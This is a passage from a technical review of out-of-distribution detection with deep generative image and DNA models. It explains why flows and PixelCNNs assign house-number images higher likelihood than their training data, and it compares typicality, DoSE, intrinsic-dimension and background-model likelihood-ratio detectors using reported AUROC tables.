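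We construct p′ by keeping p unchanged inside a small ball around each training image. Because p is bounded, these balls can be small enough to hold at most half of its probability. We spread the remaining probability, which is at least 1/2, evenly over small balls around the OOD images. These balls have a total volume of 1/(2c), so the density inside them is at least (1/2) ÷ (1/(2c)) = c. Everywhere else, p′ is zero. The training objective depends only on the density at the training images, so it has the same value for p and p′.

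However, p′ is an extreme case and clearly a poor model, because it gives zero density to almost every new image, including new images of the familiar kind. Real flows, by contrast, give training and test images similar likelihoods. The proposition also does not explain why images of house numbers in particular get a high likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the flow's inductive biases, the assumptions built into its architecture and training procedure.

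### Models trained on different images agree

If a model learns mostly general features, its training set should have little effect on how it ranks images by likelihood. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, tested this with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a million of the 80 Million Tiny Images. The Spearman correlation between likelihoods, which is 1 when two models rank all the images in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated, was above 0.96 for every pair of these models. A model trained only on house numbers therefore ranks images in nearly the same order as a model trained on animals and vehicles. For models trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST, the correlation was 0.85.

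The likelihoods can also be very close. On CIFAR-10, the Tiny Images model averaged 3.41 bits per dimension and the model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.40, which is only about 31 bits per image fewer. The CIFAR-10 images come from the Tiny Images collection, but leaving them out of the training data made no substantial difference. The Tiny Images model also had the advantage of 20 times as many training images. The gap was larger on SVHN, where the Tiny Images model averaged 2.34 bits per dimension and the model trained on SVHN averaged 2.07, a difference of about 830 bits per image.

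In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found similar agreement with a newer kind of model, a network that learns log-probabilities by methods related to diffusion. They trained two copies on separate halves of ImageNet, using 64 × 64 greyscale images. The copies' log-probabilities for the same image differed widely when each was trained on only 10 or 100 images, but were almost identical when each was trained on 100,000. The most probable images showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least probable were densely textured. Both halves come from the same dataset, so the experiment shows that the estimates are stable, but not that they carry over to other datasets.

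### How local the common features are

Schirrmeister and colleagues then tried to reproduce Glow's ranking from very little information. They took the difference between each pixel and the average of the 3 × 3 block around it, and used a histogram to estimate how common each difference was. They scored each image by adding up the logarithms of these frequencies. The score is not a true likelihood, but its correlation with Glow's likelihood was above 0.83 for SVHN and CIFAR-10 images. The correlation was above 0.95 for a small Glow model that treated each image as 16 unrelated patches of 8 × 8 pixels.

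Another test separated an image's texture from its shapes. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looks much more like the image that supplied the phases, because phases determine where edges and shapes appear. But its likelihood under Glow had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the phases.

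This fits the account of coupling layers. The amplitudes determine how strongly pixels a given distance apart are correlated (treating the image as if its opposite edges met). These correlations determine how well a weighted average of a pixel's neighbours can predict its value.

Correlations alone do not show that local features cause the failure. SVHN images are smoother than CIFAR-10 images, so any measure of smoothness will correlate somewhat with likelihood when the two datasets are pooled. Two models' likelihoods can also be highly correlated and still differ in useful ways. At a rank correlation of 0.96, about 8% of the variance in one model's ranks is unexplained by the other's, and Schirrmeister and colleagues' detector uses such differences by subtracting one model's log-likelihood from another's.

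Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence by removing the non-local information. They built a version of PixelCNN that predicts each pixel from only 24 earlier ones, no more than three rows or columns away. Its samples have consistent textures but no recognisable objects. The table compares this model with a full PixelCNN in bits per dimension. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

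| Training data | Test data | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

The local model assigns SVHN, the OOD data, 1.12 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10, the familiar data, or about 3,440 fewer bits per image. The full model, which has access to the whole image, uses 0.13 fewer bits per dimension than the local model on CIFAR-10, or about 400 fewer per image, but hardly any fewer on SVHN. This reduction favours the familiar images, as a detector needs, but is far too small to close the gap.

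Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the neighbourhood in models trained on FashionMNIST. Extending it from two rows and columns to five reduced the score on FashionMNIST from 2.93 to 2.88 bits per dimension, where lower is better, but raised it on MNIST from 1.48 to 1.51. Longer-range patterns in clothing apparently do not apply to digits, and learning them makes the model slightly worse at predicting digits.

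### Architecture or data?

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image, which makes local rules easy to learn and reuse. To test how much this matters, Schirrmeister and colleagues built a version of Glow with fully connected layers, in which every input value can affect every output value. They trained it on FashionMNIST and tested it on MNIST.

| Glow model | Bits per dimension on FashionMNIST | AUROC against MNIST |
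|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Fully connected | 4.8 | 0.81 |

The fully connected model fits the clothing much worse but detects digits much better. Its likelihoods also depend more on the training set. The correlation between likelihoods from fully connected models trained on FashionMNIST and on MNIST was −0.2, compared with 0.85 for convolutional models.

Counting dimensions or bits cannot explain why one model reverses the ranking and the other mostly gets it right, because both models use the same images, with the same small share of information about class. The architecture therefore helps determine which features dominate the likelihood and whether what the model learns about them also applies to unfamiliar images.

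The test is limited because the fully connected model differed in more than connectivity. It had 8 blocks of layers at each scale instead of 32, and its channel-mixing steps kept their random starting values. It was also tested on only one pair of greyscale datasets, whose centred objects may suit a model that learns a separate rule for each position.

Making the fit worse does not reliably improve detection either. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP models of various sizes on CelebA and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models with the worst likelihoods detected CIFAR-10 poorly. Detection improved with better fit up to a point, then declined.

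Research on how diffusion models generate new images raises the same question about architecture. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) accurately predicts the individual outputs of convolutional models, assuming only that each part of the output depends on a limited neighbourhood and that the model treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) finds a similar preference for local information across image diffusion models generally. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* argues that this preference comes from the statistics of the images. If so, any model that fits photographs well will probably rely on correlations between nearby pixels, and changing the architecture will help detection mainly by making those correlations harder to use. The fully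 connected Glow is consistent with this, since its better detection came with a loss of 1.9 bits per dimension.

Diffusion models also assign higher likelihoods to simple images. According to *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), the images with the highest likelihoods are blurry or look like cartoons, even though the training data contain no cartoons.

Li and colleagues tested detection with the Diffusion Transformer, a model trained on ImageNet, using its error in removing noise as the score. Detection worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on close-up images of textures. The model often reconstructed noisy texture images accurately, though it had never trained on that dataset. A transformer can relate distant parts of an image from its first layer, so this kind of failure does not require a purely convolutional design.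 Convolution may still play a role, because this transformer works on a compressed version of the image that a separate network computes.

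## Other explanations: typical sets, low-dimensional data and model error

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to its own training images, yet it never generates a house number. Features common to all images can explain the high likelihoods, but not why house numbers are absent from the model's samples. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, most with their own detector.

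### Typical sets

The probability of sampling from a region depends on its volume as well as the density there. In a standard Gaussian with D dimensions, the density is highest at the origin and falls as exp(−r²/2) with distance r. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r^(D−1). Multiplying the two gives the distribution of distances, which peaks near r = √D. With the 3,010 dimensions of the earlier Gaussian example, this radius is 55, and nearly all samples lie between 52 and 58 from the origin. Almost no samples fall near the origin, even though the log density there is 1,505 nats higher than at an average sample.

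Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that house numbers are like the origin: dense, but outside the "typical set" that contains almost all of the probability. Their test therefore flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a batch of M inputs from the same source, the score is

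|−(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H|,

where H is the model's entropy, which they estimate as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of M images from held-out familiar data and take the value that 99% of the batches stay below. The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST is a set of letters in many fonts.

| Model and training data | OOD data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
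|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Larger batches help because averaging M log-likelihoods divides their random variation by √M but leaves any systematic difference unchanged. In the diluted Gaussian example, OOD inputs score on average 20 nats lower than in-distribution inputs, and the standard deviation is 39 nats. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the typicality test would detect about 2% of single OOD inputs, 3% of pairs and half of batches of 25. Batching therefore helps with dilution, but only when the user knows that all the inputs in a batch come from one source, and a classifier usually has to judge one input at a time.

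For single inputs, the test corrects reversal but makes dilution worse. When the shared dimensions of the OOD data have variance 0.9, the AUROC rises from below 0.01 to 0.99, because the test treats a score 130 nats too high as evidence that an input is OOD. When the shared dimensions have the same distribution in both groups, the AUROC falls from 0.64 to 0.54, because the test also penalises familiar inputs that happen to score high.

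The test fails when OOD likelihoods fall in the usual range. This happened with NotMNIST under the PixelCNN, and with both CIFAR collections under a Glow model trained on CelebA, where the OOD average was even closer to H than the average for new CelebA images. With CIFAR-100 under a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two collections have different classes. A simpler explanation is that their likelihoods overlap because their images differ in little besides class.

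Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a sequence of 100 heads is not typical, though it is about 850 billion times as probable as any one sequence with exactly 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. A detector using the new set would accept all heads and flag the removed sequence. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore can't justify flagging all heads. An assumption about the OOD data could justify it, namely that unfamiliar sources produce very regular sequences more often than this coin does.

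### Several statistics at once

A normalizing flow computes log-likelihood by adding a latent log density and a volume term, so an input can have an ordinary log-likelihood even when both terms are unusual. Suppose familiar images have a latent log density near −5,000 and a volume term near −2,500, while an unfamiliar image has −5,500 and −2,000. Both totals are near −7,500, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can separate them.

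Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) introduce DoSE in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The method computes several statistics for each training image, estimates how common each value is, and flags test images with rare values. For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two parts. One version of DoSE fits a smooth density to each statistic separately and adds the log-densities. Another uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training values. The table gives AUROCs for single images.

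| Familiar / OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, separate densities | DoSE, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10 / the same, upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |
| CelebA / the same, mirrored | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.945 | 0.985 |

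The second row shows the benefit of looking at the parts. The third and fourth rows match what the uninformative-dimensions argument predicts. The objects change or appear upside down, the local pixel statistics hardly change, and the score stays near chance. The last row is odd because a mirrored face is still a face. The detector must be reacting to something other than content, perhaps a consistent asymmetry in lighting or a trace of how the images were processed.

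*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) combines a typicality test with the score statistic, which measures how strongly further training on an input would change the model's parameters. Each test can detect inputs that the other misses. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian whose mean is its only parameter. Training on an input at the origin would not change the mean, but the input's likelihood is atypically high. Two inputs drawn from the same Gaussian restricted to positive coordinates lie at typical distances from the origin, but both would move the mean in the same direction, and their score statistic is about 64% larger than for pairs from the unrestricted Gaussian.

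Fisher's method combines the tests by computing −2 Σ ln p_j, where p_j is the p-value of test j, the share of familiar inputs with a result at least as extreme. With p-values of 0.04 and 0.10 the statistic is 11.0, which two independent tests would exceed only 2.6% of the time on familiar data. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the combination reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.87 with two Glow models and 0.68 to 0.73 with two PixelCNN++ models. On CIFAR-100 it stayed between 0.55 and 0.60 for every model. Training details also mattered. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, typicality alone reached an AUROC of 0.70 for a Glow model trained with one optimiser and 0.48 for one trained with another.

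Other tests look for structure that the model doesn't explain. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues describe a latent code that repeats the same two numbers, scaled so that the code lies exactly on the Gaussian shell. A typicality test can't detect this code, but a test for correlation between its entries can. For images, they predict each pixel value from earlier ones and test whether the errors are correlated, which they should not be for images like the training data. With a linear Gaussian model of CIFAR-10, this test detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.02 for the same model's likelihood.

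Reversal occurs in the linear model without a neural network, so convolution and coupling layers can't be its only cause. The linear model also shows that low-level correlations alone are enough to separate this standard pair of datasets.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tests the latent codes of a continuous normalizing flow, which turns images into noise by following a differential equation. If the flow is good, the 3,072 entries of a familiar image's code should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so a single image provides thousands of draws to test. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares their distribution with the normal curve, and a second statistic uses their frequency spectrum to measure correlation. The final score is whichever of the two is more extreme relative to familiar images.

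| Familiar / OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Latent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

DoSE had reached an AUROC of 0.976 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA with Glow, so its results depend heavily on the model or on how the images are prepared. Bomatter and colleagues shrink the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones, because enlarging blurs them. They cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers switched from enlarging to shrinking.

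The latent test also did best on 19 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with an average AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78 for DoSE. Whether this is a success depends on the purpose, since a corruption such as artificial snow does not change an image's class. The test's main known failure is that it flags images with plain backgrounds, even ones from CIFAR-10, because the flow leaves visible traces of large uniform areas in the latent code. The dataset comparisons include no near-OOD pair, so they do not show whether the codes reveal a new class when the low-level statistics match.

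### Errors in the model

Zhang and colleagues prove that no single test can work for every unfamiliar distribution, even if the detector knows the familiar distribution P exactly. A detector reduces each input to a number φ(x), and many inputs share the same number. Moving some probability between inputs with the same value of φ produces a new distribution Q that differs from P, but every value of φ is as common as before. Any threshold on φ therefore flags the same fraction of inputs from both distributions, and the AUROC is 0.5.

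For example, the density of a two-dimensional standard normal P depends only on the distance from the origin. If we flip the sign of a sample's second coordinate whenever its two coordinates have opposite signs, all the samples end up in two of the four quadrants, but their densities under P have the same distribution as before. Typicality also fails here, because it is a function of the likelihood. However, the proof constructs Q so that one particular detector fails, and real OOD data may look nothing like Q. The theorem rules out a detector that needs no assumptions about the OOD data, but a detector could still work well on the kinds of data a user expects.

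They attribute the observed failures to error in the models. They find it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, even in an infinite sample, though they admit that nobody can test this. If they are right, Bishop's rule would catch every house number when used with a perfect model.

A very small model error can make unfamiliar inputs more likely than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar inputs and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that never occur. If a model moves 1% of its probability to the unfamiliar inputs, each of them gets 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ left for each familiar input. As in the earlier mixture argument, this lowers the log-likelihood of each familiar input by only 0.01 nats. With 100 unfamiliar inputs, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the drop is 0.0001 nats.

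This argument also explains why house numbers are missing from the model's samples. The earlier estimates for CIFAR-10 and SVHN put the penalty for unfamiliarity at roughly 1,000 bits per image and the entropy advantage of house numbers at about 4,300 bits. A model could match this pattern by giving all house numbers together a probability of about 2^−1,000. Individual house numbers would then score higher than individual photographs, but in practice none would ever appear among the samples.

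Removing the error also need not lower the likelihood of in-distribution data by much. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST while lowering that of MNIST. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of new FashionMNIST images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Like the earlier experiment with flows, this training required examples of the OOD data.

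Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of the assumption that the datasets do not overlap. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere, and training on continuous densities normally involves adding some noise. But slight noise is extremely unlikely to turn a photograph into a house number, so the zero in the argument only becomes a number very close to zero.

The model-error explanation is mostly compatible with the one based on uninformative dimensions, since correcting mistakes about which objects can occur improves the training objective only slightly. The two explanations differ on dilution. In the Gaussian example, even a perfect model detects OOD data poorly, because the familiar and OOD data overlap. Zhang and colleagues show that a wrong model can even outperform the correct one in such cases. They treated a pretrained Glow model as the true distribution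 and briefly trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from it. The second model fitted worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but its AUROC against CelebA was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

If model errors are the problem, an ensemble might expose them, since separately trained models may make different errors. In 2018, Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed scoring each input by its average log-likelihood over several models minus the variance between them. If five models give a photograph an average of −7,400 nats with a standard deviation of 10, its score is −7,400 − 100 = −7,500. A house number might have a higher average of −5,100 but a standard deviation of 60, so its score would be −5,100 − 3,600 = −8,700, which correctly ranks it as less familiar than the photograph.

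Choi and colleagues reported that the score separated SVHN from CIFAR-10, but later researchers could not reproduce this. Nalisnick and colleagues used five Glow models and found that the scores of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images or exceeded them. Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.143, and Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.332 with continuous flows. In Bomatter and colleagues' experiment, the variances of familiar and OOD images largely overlapped. This overlap would be expected if all the models learn the same general image features, because they would then make the same error and their agreement would not indicate whether an image is familiar.

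### High density with almost no probability

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a form such an error could take. Natural images occupy thin, curved surfaces within the space of all pixel arrays, and simpler images occupy surfaces with fewer dimensions. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the dimension of the surface around it.

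Their example is a three-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians. The Gaussian for the familiar data is shaped like a sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The Gaussian for the unfamiliar data is shaped like a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and has a total probability of δ. The density at the centre of the thread is about δσ/ε times the density at the centre of the sheet. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, it is 1,000 times as high, although only one sample in a million comes from the thread. This also explains why reversal occurs in only one direction. If the unfamiliar data had more dimensions than the familiar data, a high density over the unfamiliar data would add up to a large probability, and the model would generate such images.

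The resulting detector accepts an image as familiar only if both its likelihood and its estimated local dimension are high. For a flow, the method uses the derivatives of the map from codes to images to count the directions in which a small change to the code noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, it uses the directions in which the network would remove noise, which point towards the surface. The method sets the cut-off for "noticeably" using only training images.

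| Familiar / OOD data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, with dimension | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. The method has two thresholds, and the AUROC here assumes the best pair for every false-alarm rate, which can only be found with OOD data. Because one choice of thresholds ignores the dimension, the combined AUROC can never be lower than that of the likelihood alone. Bomatter and colleagues add that computing the derivatives requires too much computation for modern continuous flows.

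Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that familiar and OOD images do not overlap, but they do not blame poor model fit. They point out that OOD images can also score higher than the model's own samples, which follow the model's distribution by definition. A density can therefore score OOD images above the data it is compared with, even when it describes that data exactly. This does not show that the true distribution of photographs does the same, and a model that is right almost everywhere can still be wrong in a thin region of negligible volume. The disagreement is partly about whether to call such a model a poor fit.

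They present their account as complementary to the work on general image features. Geometry explains how a region of high density can contain almost no probability, and the features explain why images of house numbers lie in such a region. Intrinsic dimension measures simplicity, much as entropy does in the earlier analysis. A new class of object photographed in the same style would probably have a similar intrinsic dimension, so the second threshold would do little to help detect it.

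### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise a more basic objection, which applies even to a perfect model. Recording the data as z = f(x), with f invertible, divides the density at each point by |f′(x)|, the same correction for stretching that normalizing flows use. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so the density is 0.2 at 0.1 and 1.8 at 0.9. If we record z = x⁴ instead, the density at the transformed point is 2x/(4x³), or 1/(2x²). The point that was 0.1 now has density 50, and the point that was 0.9 has density 0.62. The ranking has reversed, even though z contains the same information as x. With z = x², the cumulative distribution function of x, every point has density 1, so density no longer ranks the points. A typicality test fails there too, because every point is equally typical.

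Rescaling the data doesn't change how points rank by density, because it changes every log density by the same amount. Only uneven stretching alters the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh prove that stretching a single coordinate in the right way can give the points almost any densities. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point while the overall distribution stays exactly the same. There is no special reason to treat pixel values as the right coordinates, since they reflect choices about camera sensors, image processing and resizing.

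Zhang and colleagues reply that stretching the coordinates cannot raise a density of zero, so OOD data that never occur in the familiar distribution rank lowest in any coordinates. Discrete data are also difficult for this explanation. A PixelCNN gives each image a probability rather than a density, and relabelling the images does not change their probabilities, yet it ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10, as flows do. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not apply directly to discrete data, but note that the choice of categories can have a similar effect. Their argument shows that a density ranking has no guaranteed meaning, but it does not predict which images will rank highest in practice.

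The proof does limit what removing uninformative dimensions can achieve, because it also covers representations that contain only task-relevant information, which can be stretched unevenly too. Even with well-chosen features, then, treating low density as a sign of unfamiliarity needs a justification. The ratio of two densities avoids this problem because, at each point, f stretches the space by the same factor for both, and the factor cancels. But using a ratio requires choosing the second density, which amounts to guessing what unfamiliar data look like.

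## Subtracting the likelihood of a background model

To form a density ratio, Ren and colleagues use a second generative model, called the background model. It should learn what the training data have in common with other data, but not what is specific to the training classes. Subtracting its log-likelihood from the main model's should cancel the background's contribution and leave a score that depends mostly on the class.

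### Black pixels and GC-content

Ren and colleagues arrived at this method by looking for simple properties that predict the likelihood. For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of pixels that are exactly zero, which make up the black background. The clothing images with the highest likelihoods were mostly sandals, which leave much of the image black, and the highest-scoring MNIST digits were mostly 1s.

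Ren and colleagues also mapped how much each pixel contributes to an image's log-likelihood. Background pixels dominated the maps for both datasets.

In DNA, the corresponding property is GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, and related bacteria tend to have similar values. Ren and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts each letter from the earlier ones, on 250-letter fragments from ten known genera (groups of related species). The log-likelihood it assigned to a fragment depended heavily on GC-content, so a fragment from an unknown genus could score high because of its GC-content alone.

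A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the model captures only the letter frequencies of its training data, in which 60% of the letters are G or C. It gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each, and A and T 0.2 each. A 250-letter fragment with a GC-content of 70% then has a log-likelihood about 20 nats higher than one with 50%, whatever order the letters are in.

### The ratio and its assumptions

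Suppose that every input x consists of a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which holds the patterns specific to the training classes. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is a product:

p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S).

Let p be the main model and p_0 the background model. The log-likelihood ratio is then

log p(x) − log p_0(x) = [log p(x_B) − log p_0(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log p_0(x_S)].

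Besides independence, the method assumes that both models fit the background equally well, which makes the first bracket close to zero. It also assumes that the main model's distribution over semantic parts is more sharply peaked than the background model's, so the second bracket is clearly positive only when the semantic part is familiar. The score uses only the two likelihoods of the whole input, so there is no need to work out which pixels belong to which part.

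Independence between object and background is doubtful for photographs, since horses stand on grass more often than in living rooms. With autoregressive models, a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the terms log p(x_d | x_<d) at the background positions add up to about the same total under both models.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the background model matches the main model in the 3,000 shared dimensions but gives the 10 informative ones a variance of 5 instead of 1. The shared terms cancel exactly, so the ratio ranks inputs by their informative dimensions alone. In principle, this corrects both dilution and reversal. The AUROC rises from 0.64 to above 0.99 in the dilution case, and from below 0.01 to above 0.99 in the reversal case, where the shared dimensions of the OOD data have variance 0.9.

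The cancellation has to be accurate, though. With this background model, the informative dimensions give familiar inputs an average lead of 16 nats. If the background model overestimates the variance of the shared dimensions by 12%, each shared dimension leaves a small remainder. When the OOD data have variance 0.9 in those dimensions, the 3,000 remainders add up to about 16 nats in favour of the OOD inputs. This cancels the lead, and the AUROC falls back to about 0.5.

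### Training on damaged copies

Ren and colleagues train the background model, which has the same architecture as the main model, on randomly corrupted copies of the training data. They select each position independently with probability μ and replace its value with one drawn at random from the 256 pixel values or the four DNA letters. Replacing 10 to 20% of positions worked well in most of their experiments. They optionally add a penalty on large network weights, which also discourages the model from memorising detail.

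The noise should destroy the semantic part while mostly preserving the background. At a noise rate of 10%, a sequence's GC-content falls from 60% to 59%, but a pattern of 20 specific letters has only a 12% chance of having none of its positions selected.

The background does not cancel completely, because the two models can fit it only roughly equally well. If 10% of pixels are random, an ideal model of the damaged images never gives any pixel value a probability much above 0.9, while the main model can give a black pixel surrounded by black a probability close to 1. Each such pixel adds about 0.1 nats to the log-likelihood ratio, or 50 nats for an image with 500 of them. In practice, the per-pixel maps showed that the ratio came mostly from the objects.

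Someone still has to choose μ and the strength of the penalty. Ren and colleagues chose them using OOD data that differed from the final test data: NotMNIST letters for the FashionMNIST model, greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA model, whose test set contained genera discovered later. Neither generative model trains on these examples, but the method as tested depends on them. The best μ was 10% for CIFAR-10. For FashionMNIST it was 30% in most runs, which is above the recommended range.

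### Results on images and bacteria

The table gives average AUROCs. The last column shows an ensemble of 20 classifiers, which, unlike the ratio, requires class labels.

| Familiar / OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio, noise only | Ratio, noise and weight penalty | 20 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 | 0.857 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
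| Known / unknown bacteria | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.695 |

The ratio removed both reversals on images. On bacteria it beat every other method in the comparison, but at a true-positive rate of 80% its false-positive rate was still 47%, down from 66%. The ratio was roughly independent of GC-content, so something else must cause most of the remaining errors. Genetic similarity is one likely cause, since the ratio detected unknown genera better the further they were from their nearest known relative, with a correlation of 0.57 between distance and AUROC.

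The tuning results are less encouraging than the test results. Ren and colleagues tried nine combinations of noise rate and weight penalty on FashionMNIST against NotMNIST. The AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.80 and was below 0.5 for six of the combinations. The researchers also tuned the method without real OOD data, using clothing images with 2% of their pixels replaced instead. The combination chosen this way reached 0.958 on the digits of MNIST but had scored only 0.41 on the letters of NotMNIST.

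### A background model of images in general

Schirrmeister and colleagues train the background model on a broad collection of real images instead of the damaged copies. They use the Glow model trained on Tiny Images, described earlier. The main model starts from the background model's weights and continues training on the familiar data. One background model can therefore be used with many familiar datasets, and there is no noise rate to choose.

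The table gives AUROCs for a Glow main model with different second terms. LSUN is a collection of photographs of rooms and other scenes.

| Familiar / OOD data | Nothing subtracted | PNG file size | General Glow | General PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
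| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the two models do not fit the background equally well. PixelCNN++ predicts images better than Glow, and its advantage is larger on the CIFAR images than on SVHN. Subtracting the PixelCNN++ log-likelihood therefore penalizes CIFAR-10 images more than SVHN images, and SVHN images still tend to score higher. When both models were PixelCNN++, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.944.

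The general model improved detection even on medical scans. With one type of magnetic resonance image as the familiar data and three other types as OOD data, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.533. Subtracting the likelihood of the Tiny Images model raised it to 0.683, and subtracting the likelihood of a model trained on all four types raised it to 0.783. However, the training data for that last model included the three OOD types.

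### Why near-OOD data benefit less

Subtracting the general Glow's log-likelihood raised the AUROC by 0.85 for SVHN but by only 0.15 for CIFAR-100. Part of the reason is that SVHN images are simple, which gives them a systematic advantage of thousands of bits over CIFAR-10 images, and removing that advantage changes the ranking completely. CIFAR-100 images have no such advantage, so subtraction can only reduce the random variation that hides a small difference.

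Subtraction does reduce this variation. If the scores of both groups are roughly normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.517 means that the group averages are 0.06 standard deviations apart, and 0.668 means 0.61. Subtraction therefore increased the separation tenfold, as expected if dilution was the problem, but the two groups still overlap heavily. For SVHN, the separation after subtraction was 2.2 standard deviations.

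Little remains after the subtraction because the general model already fits CIFAR-10, which was drawn from Tiny Images, almost as well as a model trained on CIFAR-10 does. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowers the negative log-likelihood by only about 150 bits per image, out of a total of more than 10,000. This reduction is the average log-likelihood ratio. For SVHN the reduction is about 860 bits, and detection is perfect when SVHN is the in-distribution dataset.

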